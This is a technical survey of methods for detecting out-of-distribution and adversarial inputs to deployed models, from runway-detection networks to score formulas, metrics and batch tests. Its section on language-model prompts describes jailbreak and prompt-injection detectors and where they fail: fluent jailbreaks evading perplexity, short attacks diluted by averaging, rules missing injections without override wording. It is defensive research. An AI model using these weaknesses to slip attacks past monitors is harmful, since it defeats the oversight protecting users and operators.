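# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs to deployed AI models

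## What contaminated input is and how a detector reports it

A machine-learning model learns from examples. Its developers then validate it by running it on further examples, usually of the same kind, and counting how often it is right. The result holds for inputs of that kind. In use, the model may receive other kinds of input, and an ordinary image classifier or object detector returns an answer for those too, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to recognise such inputs while the system is running, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and relate the field to similar ones, such as anomaly detection, novelty detection and outlier detection, which developed largely in isolation from one another.

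### Fog, an unfamiliar airport and a tampered image

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a camera system that helps an aircraft land. Its neural network receives an image from the approach and draws a box around the runway. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways.

Fog lowers contrast and blurs edges in the image, but the runway hasn't moved, so the correct box stays the same. This is an example of covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change between training and use in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. A new camera or a noisy sensor can also cause covariate shift.

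Next the aircraft approaches an airport that was absent from the training images. That alone is nothing unusual. Dario and colleagues' ordinary test set consists of 79 runways that the network had never met, and finding new runways is the network's job. But suppose that this airport has only a round landing pad for air taxis. The network has a single label, "runway", and any box it draws around the pad is wrong. Semantic shift is the arrival of content for which the model has no correct label. (The runway network could still draw no box at all, so the definition fits it a little loosely. It fits a classifier with a fixed list of answers better: Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the example of a frog presented to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs.)

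Last, someone alters the image's pixels by amounts too small for a pilot to notice, calculated so that the network misses the runway. The result is an adversarial input, one deliberately crafted to make the model err or misbehave. An attacker who knows that a detector screens the images, and designs the alterations to get past it as well, is called adaptive.

The same distinctions apply to text. For a language model that routes customers' letters to departments, a letter full of typing errors is covariate shift, a complaint about a service that no department handles is semantic shift, and a letter with a hidden passage written to force a particular answer is adversarial. These distinctions are harder to apply to a chatbot that writes free text, because it has no fixed list of correct answers.

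Covariate and semantic shift can also occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. In its example of a driving system, a bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no bicycle category, and nightfall is a covariate shift, so a bicycle at night would be both.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should raise an alarm. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a good model should handle familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, and that a detector should not reject them. Yang and colleagues mostly agree, and propose that OOD detection should look for inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where developers may prefer a model that declines anything unlike its training data. A landing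 system seems closer to these high-risk uses than to ordinary ones.

### The input stream as a mixture

A contaminated input is one that does not come from the process on which the developers validated the model, whether by accident or by design. Write P for the distribution of inputs that the validated process produces, and Q for the distribution of everything else that reaches the model. The input stream is then a mixture:

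(1 − ε)P + εQ

Each new input is independently drawn from Q with probability ε, and otherwise from P. Inputs from Q are contaminated, and ε is the contamination rate, or the share of the stream that is contaminated. At ε = 0.02, about 200 of every 10,000 inputs come from Q.

The developers have a sample from P, their validation data, but they do not know ε or Q, which makes detection difficult. A detector cannot simply learn what contaminated inputs look like, because Q may be fog this month and a cracked lens the next. An adaptive attacker is harder to handle because they choose Q after studying the detector. The formula is also a simplification, because it treats inputs as independent draws with a constant contamination rate, while real contamination tends to come in runs. Inside a fog bank, for example, every frame is foggy, so ε is close to 1 for those minutes.

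Contaminated and OOD inputs overlap heavily but are not identical, because "OOD" is defined relative to the training data and "contaminated" relative to the validated process. If developers train a network on clear images but also validate it in light mist, an image taken in light mist is OOD but not contaminated.

This report uses "contamination" in a sense close to that of statistics, where, as Yang and colleagues describe it, outlier detection picks the odd observations out of a "contaminated dataset". In work on language models, the word usually refers to an unrelated problem, in which test questions leak into the training data and inflate the test score.

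### Three regions of input space

An input to a model can be acceptable in three senses, and each sense defines its own region in the space of all possible inputs.

The operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions under which a system should work. EASA (2024), the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and expects a range and a distribution for each operating parameter. Dario and colleagues' ODD requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, seen in clear daylight without fog or rain, from inside an approach cone that starts three nautical miles out. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) uses a drone in the role of an air taxi, with a camera to detect people on the landing site. The drone's ODD limits altitude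 to between 20 and 50 metres, speed to 10 metres per second, the camera angle to within 10 degrees of its normal position, and flights to a fenced area of one airfield.

The training distribution is the population from which the training examples come. Nobody specifies this population, so only the sample is available. It need not match the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked an existing collection of 12,212 runway images against the approach cone, found that only about 64% fell inside, and discarded the rest before training. They draw the training distribution as a region within the ODD, which reflects good practice more than the data people usually have.

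The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. Guérin and colleagues write it as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the true one. Retrain the model and its scope changes, even if the task and the data do not. Nobody can map the scope in full, because that would take the true answer for every possible input.

The training distribution and the model scope don't coincide, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs does not reliably detect errors. Guérin and colleagues tested an image classifier on brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier was right on 80.4% of the images, compared with 93.7% of the originals. If the brightened photographs count as OOD, most of them are OOD inputs that the classifier handled correctly. The classifier also got 127 of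 its 50,000 training images wrong, and those are as clearly in-distribution as an input can be. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches errors, and in their experiments even a perfect OOD detector would have missed some.

The edge of the training distribution is unclear. The classifier's accuracy was 55.2% at a brightness factor of 3 and 37.9% at 4, with no obvious point at which the images became OOD. To address this, Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. This definition is precise, but it applies to a set of images rather than a single image, and it depends on the model.

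Fog complicates things further. Dario and colleagues' ODD excludes it, so a foggy image is strictly a violation of the ODD. Yet they test fog as an OOD corruption, because the data attached to each image record the aircraft's position and attitude and nothing about the weather. (In their heaviest simulated fog the network was still right on about 71% of images.)

### Where adversarial inputs belong

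Guérin and colleagues found three notions of OOD data in the literature: novelty (their name for semantic shift), covariate shift, and adversarial attack. They distinguish an attack from covariate shift by the malicious intent behind it. Dario and colleagues instead class adversarial attacks as in-distribution errors, meaning inputs that lie inside the training distribution but still make the model fail. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet are co-authors of both papers. Yang and colleagues treat adversarial inputs as a form of covariate shift, as does *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) gives a reason for this classification: such inputs often deviate significantly from the training distribution.

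I think much of this comes down to what one means by distance.

 

A tampered image is very close to the original in appearance and in the size of the change to each pixel, but it may be very far away in probability, since a camera would almost never produce that exact pattern of tiny changes. If adversarial inputs lie outside the training distribution, a detector that examines only the image has a chance of catching them. If they lie inside, such a detector ought to accept them, and detection has to rely on the network's internal activity or its output, as it does in the work of Dario and colleagues. A tampered image is "contaminated input" in either case, because the term refers to origin and the image did not come from the validated process.

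### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a numerical score. Torens and colleagues describe a simple one based on image brightness. The detector counts how often each brightness value occurs in the training images and compares each new image with that distribution. The rarer the new image's brightness, the more suspicious it is. Many published scores instead measure how normal an input is. The operator sets a threshold, and a score beyond it raises an alarm.

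Suppose that 10,000 inputs arrive at a contamination rate of 2%, and that the operator has set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. The counts here are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated inputs | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Ordinary inputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

The detection rate is the share of contaminated inputs that raise an alarm, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that raise one, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. The threshold in this example does accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so if all 200 contaminated inputs are OOD, FPR@95 is 50 of 200, or 25%.

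None of these rates depends on ε, but the share of alarms that are genuine does. Only 150 of the 640 alarms in the table are genuine, about 23%. At a contamination rate of 20%, the same detector would raise 1,500 genuine alarms and 400 false ones, so about 79% would be genuine.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random contaminated input scores as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three contaminated inputs score 9, 7 and 3, and four ordinary ones score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The contaminated input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

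A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator has to use. The counts in the table, for example, are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.99, depending on how the scores are distributed within each side of the threshold.

Papers differ in which class they call "positive", so their false positive rates may not be comparable. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted. The "FPR" in FPR@95 follows that convention. For Dario and colleagues, a positive is an input that the monitor rejects, so a false positive is a correct prediction thrown away. In the table, the "false positive rate" would be 25% under the first convention and 5% under the second. Dario and colleagues also count model errors instead of contaminated inputs, and divide by all images. Swapping the classes and reversing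 the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but changes the area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure. Yang and colleagues note that this second measure has two variants for that reason.

### Envelope monitoring

Envelope monitoring checks, during operation, that a system remains within the conditions for which its developers validated it. The engineering literature more often calls this ODD monitoring or runtime monitoring, though "runtime monitoring" also covers components that check a model's outputs for errors. "Envelope" also has related uses, for example in the Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing*, where it concerns tests at a system's boundary conditions.

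For EASA, the ODD both guides the collection of training data and provides the framework for monitoring data in operation. Some monitors are meant to give advance warning. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines a monitor as a component that predicts, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

Part of the check needs no machine learning. Instruments measure altitude, speed and position, and a rule checks whether each is within its permitted range. Torens and colleagues combine such rules with statistics of the camera image. The rules alone are not enough, because the landing aircraft can be exactly on its approach path, with position and attitude in range, while the camera image shows fog or a landing pad, or has been tampered with. No instrument detects these problems, so the detector has to raise the alarm using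 a score it computes from the image or from the network's response to it.

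## Scores for a single input

A detector can take its score from several points in a neural network. The network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a classifier, the last list before the final layer is the feature vector, written h, which has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a small image network. The final layer combines these features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

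p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Output scores use the logits or the probabilities. Feature scores use h or the values in an earlier layer. Scores in a third group use only the input, without the classifier.

### Output scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the class the model chose. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, on the assumption that a classifier divides its probability more evenly when an input fits none of its classes. This assumption holds only loosely, because when they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Real digits mostly scored even higher, so the score still separated the two fairly well (AUROC 0.90), but the 91% is not a reliable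 estimate of the chance that the noise was a digit.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The score reflects doubt about which label to choose, while the operator wants to know whether any label applies. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. An ordinary photograph that shows two of the model's classes, however, gets a low top probability.

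Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (6, 1, 0) for one input and (1, −4, −5) for another. The second list is the first with 5 subtracted from each entry, so both inputs get a top probability of 0.991.

The maximum logit keeps the overall level of the logits. It is 6 for the first input and 1 for the second, and a low value is suspicious. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends it as a baseline for classifiers with many classes, some of which often look alike, such as breeds of dog. A clear photograph of a dog might produce the logits (6, 6, 0). The top probability then drops to 0.499, but the maximum logit is still 6.

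The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced for this purpose, uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j)

High energy is suspicious. In the first example the log-sum-exps are 6.01 and 1.01, so the energies are −6.01 and −1.01, and energy separates the two inputs about as well as the maximum logit does. The two scores are close relatives:

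−E(x) = max f_k − log(max p_k)

The negative energy therefore exceeds the top logit by at most log K, or 2.3 for ten classes. Oddly, of two inputs with the same top logit, the more ambiguous one has lower energy and so looks more normal. The dog photograph has an energy of −6.69, compared with −6.01 for the unambiguous input.

Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images that resembles the worked example. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a softmax score of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. They argue that such differences in energy are to be expected because training raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum, and so lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This argument is incomplete because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which would not change if the network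 added a constant to all of an input's logits. Training therefore does not directly fix the level that energy measures.

The same scores work on text classifiers, such as the model that routes letters to departments. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) compared them on a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent. Softmax scores clustered near the maximum for both familiar and unfamiliar requests, and energy scores separated the two better.

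ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax score but makes two changes. First, it divides every logit by a temperature T, which can be as high as 1,000:

S(x; T) = max_k exp(f_k / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

At T = 1, the score depends mostly on the top logit's lead over the runner-up. At a very high temperature, it depends on the top logit's lead over the average logit, so raising T can reverse the order of two inputs. For example, the logits (6, 5, −10) have a top probability of only 0.731 at T = 1, compared with 0.991 for (6, 1, 0). But their top logit has a larger lead over the average, 5.67 against 3.67. Changing T does not recover the logits' overall level, so (6, 1, 0) and (1, −4, −5), which differ only by a constant, remain tied at every T.

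ODIN's other change is to the input. It computes how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by a fixed small step η in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The detector then runs the network again and uses the score of x̃. ODIN relies on the observation that perturbing the input this way raises the scores of ordinary images more than those of OOD images. An attacker can use a similar calculation to lower the score of the correct class.

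Both T and η need tuning. Liang and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set, and report that the choice of OOD images seemed unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this procedure gives a separate step size for every OOD test set, and replaces it with a search that needs no OOD images. An operator who does not know what kind of OOD inputs to expect can use only the newer search.

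ReAct is a correction that an operator can apply before computing energy or another output score. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, observed that OOD images tend to produce very high values in a few features, whereas ordinary images produce a more even pattern. These spikes pass through the final layer and inflate the logits, so the unfamiliar image looks familiar. ReAct caps each feature at a level c and recomputes the logits:

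h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

With c = 1, the features (0.4, 0.7, 5.0) become (0.4, 0.7, 1.0). Sun, Guo and Li set c at the 90th percentile of feature values on ordinary images, a percentile they chose using pure-noise images. The cap nearly halved the energy score's average FPR@95 on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It also removed some useful signal, lowering classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. The operator can avoid that loss by classifying accepted images with the original features.

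### Feature scores

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features lie from the nearest class. They run the training images through the network and compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how much the features vary around the class means and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

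d²(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

An input with a large Mahalanobis distance is suspicious. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary little. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, while the second is four standard deviations away.

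The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such features would lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, but other distributions can lead to that form too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the features of each class in a trained network and rejected the Gaussian assumption. With a large sample, though, such a test can reject the assumption because of small deviations, so this result alone does not show that the distance is a poor score.

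Lee and colleagues also nudge the input as ODIN does, but to reduce the distance, and combine distances from several layers using weights fitted on validation examples. In their test with CIFAR-10 as ordinary data and house numbers as OOD data, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the full method detected 96.4%. A "Mahalanobis" result in a paper may come from either version.

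Sun, Ming and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. They scale every feature vector to length 1, z = h/‖h‖, and store the scaled vectors of the training images. For a new input, they compute its distance to each stored vector and take the k-th smallest:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

They assume that ordinary inputs have close neighbours in the training data and OOD inputs do not, so a large distance is again suspicious. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which also keeps one odd training image from making a strange input look normal. They report that plain nearest-neighbour distance on the features of a standard classifier worked poorly, and they credit the improvement to the scaling and to a compact feature space.

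The two distances give conflicting scores when a class has an irregular shape. Suppose photographs of cats form two clusters, one for faces and one for cats seen from behind. The class mean lies in the gap between them, so an input near the mean has a Mahalanobis distance close to zero even though its nearest neighbours are far away.

A nearest-neighbour detector needs only ordinary data to set its threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the k-th-neighbour distance for every item in a reference set and sorts the results. With 10,000 items and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th distance. Held-out images are a safer reference set than the training data. A network's features can cluster more tightly for images it was trained on than for new ones, so a threshold set on training images may not meet the target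 in operation.

Storing the vectors takes about 100 megabytes of memory for 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers, at four bytes each. Search is less of a problem than memory, since Sun, Ming and colleagues point to approximate methods that search billions of images in milliseconds.

ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses both features and logits. It finds the directions in which the features of ordinary inputs vary most, and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. It then converts this remainder into a logit for a fictitious extra class. A high softmax probability for that class suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Combining features and logits helps only if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simpler hybrid, which adds the normalised Mahalanobis and maximum-softmax scores. Neither consistently did better than the Mahalanobis distance or the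 maximum softmax probability alone.

Box abstraction uses ranges instead of distances. Dario and colleagues applied it to their runway detector. They collected the logits from the network's correct runway detections in the training images and divided them into groups. They then placed a box around each group, defined by a minimum and a maximum for each logit. A new detection raises an alarm if its logits fall outside every box. For example, if a group's two logits ranged from 2 to 5 and from −1 to 1, (4, 0) would pass, but (4, 3) would raise an alarm unless another box contained it.

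The check takes only a few comparisons. It is crude, because a single extreme training value can enlarge a box, and the corners of a box may contain no training examples. Dario and colleagues kept only correct detections so that the boxes would describe the model scope rather than the training distribution.

All of these methods depend on the features that the network learned, and no distance formula can recover a difference that those features do not contain. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

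### Scores from the input itself

Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input and any accompanying sensor data. If a score uses the network's features or logits, an alarm may mean either that the input is unusual or that the network has misinterpreted an ordinary one.

For their own monitor, they computed four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy. Entropy measures how varied an image's pixel values are. If p_i is the share of pixels with brightness level i, then

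H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 256 brightness levels equally often has an entropy of 8 bits. Dario and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a bounded range, to each property's values in the training images. They set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example 1%, and flagged any image with at least one property outside its limits. Checking four properties this way raises more false alarms than checking one. If each check independently flagged 1% of ordinary images, the four together would flag 3.9%.

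This method assumes that contamination changes the general appearance of an image, as fog and sensor noise usually do. But a round landing pad photographed in good light may have the same brightness, saturation, entropy and edges as a runway, in which case the method would not flag it.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image x into a short code and then rebuilds an image x̂ from it. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², can be used as a score. A large error is suspicious, on the assumption that the autoencoder has learned to rebuild only the kind of image it was trained on. The error also depends on how much detail the image has, so an almost blank image can score low even if it is unlike the training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a related idea, adding a component to the classifier to reconstruct the classifier's input. This beat their softmax baseline on some tasks but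 not on others.

A generative model learns the distribution of the training inputs, and some can compute the density p(x) that they assign to a new input. A detector can use −log p(x) as its score, which is high for improbable inputs. A normalising flow, which transforms simple random noise into images through reversible steps, computes this score exactly. For a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, the detector can use the denoising loss instead. Likelihood scores can fail because generative models sometimes assign OOD images higher likelihoods than ordinary ones.

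### Ensembles and training with outliers

An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately on the same task. The data determine the answer for ordinary inputs, so the networks should agree on them. They may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, where the data leave more freedom. Write p for the probabilities from one network and p̄ for the average over all of them. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

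H(p̄) = average of H(p) + disagreement

Li and colleagues describe the first part as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and the second as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is correct. Suppose two networks give a pair of classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is the remaining 0.53 bits. If both networks instead gave (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, because all of the uncertainty would come from ambiguity in the input.

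Li and colleagues object that more ordinary data should make disagreement vanish even on OOD inputs, because the data eventually determine which parameters are correct. In their experiment, detection did get worse as the training set grew, but they varied only a linear final layer on top of fixed features. Whole networks can fit the same data in many different ways, so disagreement in an ensemble of them may shrink less.

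The scores so far need no special training of the classifier. Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The developers collect a set of outliers, D_out, alongside the ordinary training set, D_in, and train the classifier to give every class the same probability on the outliers. As Li and colleagues write it, the loss is

L = mean over D_in of CE(p(x), y) + α · mean over D_out of CE(p(x′), u)

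CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer, y is the correct label, u is the uniform distribution over the K classes, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The penalty for one outlier is −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k. If an outlier produces the logits (6, 1, 0), the penalty is 3.68, and it falls to its minimum of log 3, or 1.10, when all three classes have equal probability. After this training, a simple output score should be lower on outliers.

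Liu and colleagues train on energy instead, by adding this term to the ordinary loss:

L_energy = mean over D_in of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean over D_out of max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

The term penalises ordinary inputs with energy above a level m_in and outliers with energy below a higher level m_out. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), outlier exposure forces uniform probabilities on the outliers, while energy-based training directly widens the energy gap. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, energy-based training had a lower average FPR@95 than outlier exposure. Their outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, from which they removed every image that also appeared in the CIFAR sets.

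Both methods depend on how well the collected outliers represent the ones that arrive later. Li and colleagues show this with a related method that adds an extra "other" class to the classifier. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. In another of their experiments, outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, apparently because the model had learned to be uncertain over too wide a range of inputs.

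### Prompts to language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarises how improbable a prompt of n tokens is to the model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}))

If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their perplexity is 2.8. If each has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. A high value is suspicious, assuming ordinary prompts are fairly predictable.

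Perplexity scores catch some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce output that its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. Some jailbreaks include an appended string of tokens that an algorithm has optimised for this purpose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, observe that such optimisation produces prompts with high perplexity if it aims only at the harmful answer. Jailbreaks written in fluent prose do not have this high perplexity. Averaging over a whole text can also hide a short attack. For example, if a letter has 100 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 10 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 35. Scoring short passages separately reduces this dilution.

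Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a prompt is relative to the language model's training text, which may differ greatly from the text a particular deployment receives. For example, a recipe sent to the model that routes customers' letters would have low perplexity, even though no department handles recipes. A detector can instead measure how far the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its content, is from the embeddings of past letters, using the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour formulas above. The language model's hidden states, the vectors passed between its layers, can be used in place of embeddings.

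Zhang and colleagues build a more elaborate detector, MTK, from hidden states. At each layer of the language model, it finds a new prompt's nearest benign neighbours in a fixed bank of reference prompts and records their ranks. A benign prompt should stay among benign neighbours at every layer. A jailbreak tends to start close to openly malicious requests and move towards benign ones in later layers, so its sequence of ranks is different. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, learns the usual sequences from benign prompts and flags unusual ones. MTK averaged an AUROC of 0.94 across ten attacks on one language model, Llama2-7B.

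MTK needs no jailbreaks for training, but it does need a small set of known malicious requests as reference points, so it measures more than unfamiliarity. It also works on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, because their language layers have the same basic structure.

Trained classifiers instead learn from labelled examples of attacks. Most examine the text of the prompt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, and PIGuard, which is designed to reduce false alarms on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. These tools target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, like the hidden passage in the customer's letter. Other classifiers take hidden states as input, so a detector that uses hidden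 states does not necessarily measure unfamiliarity. Of the 19 earlier jailbreak detectors that Zhang and colleagues compare, only six need no jailbreak examples for training.

The difference lies in what each kind of detector learns. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary prompts and q(x) the density of the attacks in the training set. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier outputs

q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

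The classifier's output is close to 1 for prompts that resemble the training attacks, including paraphrases of them. A new kind of attack may fall where both p and q are almost zero. The training data barely constrain the output there, and the classifier may well label the attack harmless. Perplexity and distance to ordinary prompts do not use q, so they can flag new kinds of attack. They also flag a harmless letter in an unusual dialect, and they miss an attack in ordinary language, which a trained classifier might catch.

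Rules and stored examples depend even more on known attacks. A rule searches for fixed patterns, such as a phrase that tells the model to ignore its instructions, and a similarity search compares the prompt with a store of past attacks. Munirathinam, an independent developer, found that his tool's rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly override the model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections without such wording. He also adapted a method from genetics to align prompts with known attacks word by word, accepting synonyms. It caught more paraphrases on one test set, but on another it raised ten additional false alarms among 339 harmless prompts. Because he was testing his own tool, these figures help show how the methods work but are weaker evidence of their accuracy.

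### Requirements and reach of each score

"Cost" here means the extra computation for each input once the detector is in place. "OOD examples" includes examples of attacks.

| Score | Access needed | OOD examples needed | Cost | Shift it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Class probabilities | No | Negligible | Covariate or semantic shift that leaves several labels plausible |
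| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | No | Negligible | Either shift, if it lowers the logits overall |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | For tuning, in the original version | One backward and one extra forward pass | Either shift, if the input step raises the score less than usual |
| ReAct with energy | Features and final layer | Noise images, to choose the cap | Negligible | As for energy, including inputs whose feature spikes inflate the logits |
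| Mahalanobis distance | Features and labelled training data | Not for the plain version | One distance per class | Either shift, if it moves features away from every class mean |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features and stored training features | No | A search through the stored features | Either shift, if it moves features into sparse regions |
| ViM | Features and logits | No | Low | Either shift, if features leave their usual directions or logits fall |
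| Box abstraction | Internal values or logits, and correct training predictions | No | A few comparisons | Either shift, and some model errors, if values leave the recorded ranges |
| Image properties | Input only | No | Low | Mainly covariate shift, such as changes in light, contrast or noise |
| Reconstruction error | Input and an autoencoder | No | One pass through the autoencoder | Either shift, if the autoencoder cannot rebuild the input |
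| Likelihood | Input and a generative model | No | One pass, or several for some diffusion scores | Either shift in principle, but unreliable |
| Ensemble disagreement | Probabilities from several networks | No | One pass per network | Either shift, if it makes the networks disagree |
| Outlier exposure | Ability to retrain the classifier | Yes | None beyond the output score | Mainly semantic shift that resembles the training outliers |
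| Perplexity | Token probabilities | No | One pass through a language model | Garbled or improbable text, including some optimised attacks |
| Embedding or hidden-state distance | Embeddings or hidden states, and ordinary prompts | Not for plain distance; MTK uses known malicious requests | A comparison with stored prompts, at every layer for MTK | Unfamiliar topics or styles; for MTK, jailbreaks |
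| Trained prompt classifier | Prompt text or hidden states | Yes, labelled attacks | One pass through a classifier, often small | Attacks that resemble the training examples |

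## Tests on batches and streams of inputs

Many contaminated inputs get scores within the ordinary range, so no threshold can separate them from ordinary inputs. They can still shift the average score of a batch, and this shift is easier to detect in a larger batch because the average varies less by chance. A test on many inputs can therefore reveal a change in the stream that no single score shows, though it does not identify the inputs responsible.

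### How many inputs a test needs

Rescale a detector's score so that ordinary inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that contaminated inputs have a mean of d. At a contamination rate of ε, the mean score of the stream is εd. The average of n independent scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when this average exceeds 1.645/√n. For a 90% chance of an alarm, which statisticians call a power of 90%, the true mean has to be another 1.282/√n higher:

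εd = (1.645 + 1.282)/√n, so n ≈ 8.6/(εd)²

With ε = 2% and d = 2, εd is 0.04, and the test needs some 5,400 inputs.

The number of inputs needed is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the contamination rate to ε = 1% quadruples it to about 21,000. Inside a fog bank, where ε is close to 1, three frames are enough. The formula also covers changes too faint to detect reliably in a single image. If a slightly dirty lens raises every score by 0.2 standard deviations and the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC for single images is 0.56, barely above chance, but a batch of about 215 images is enough to detect the change.

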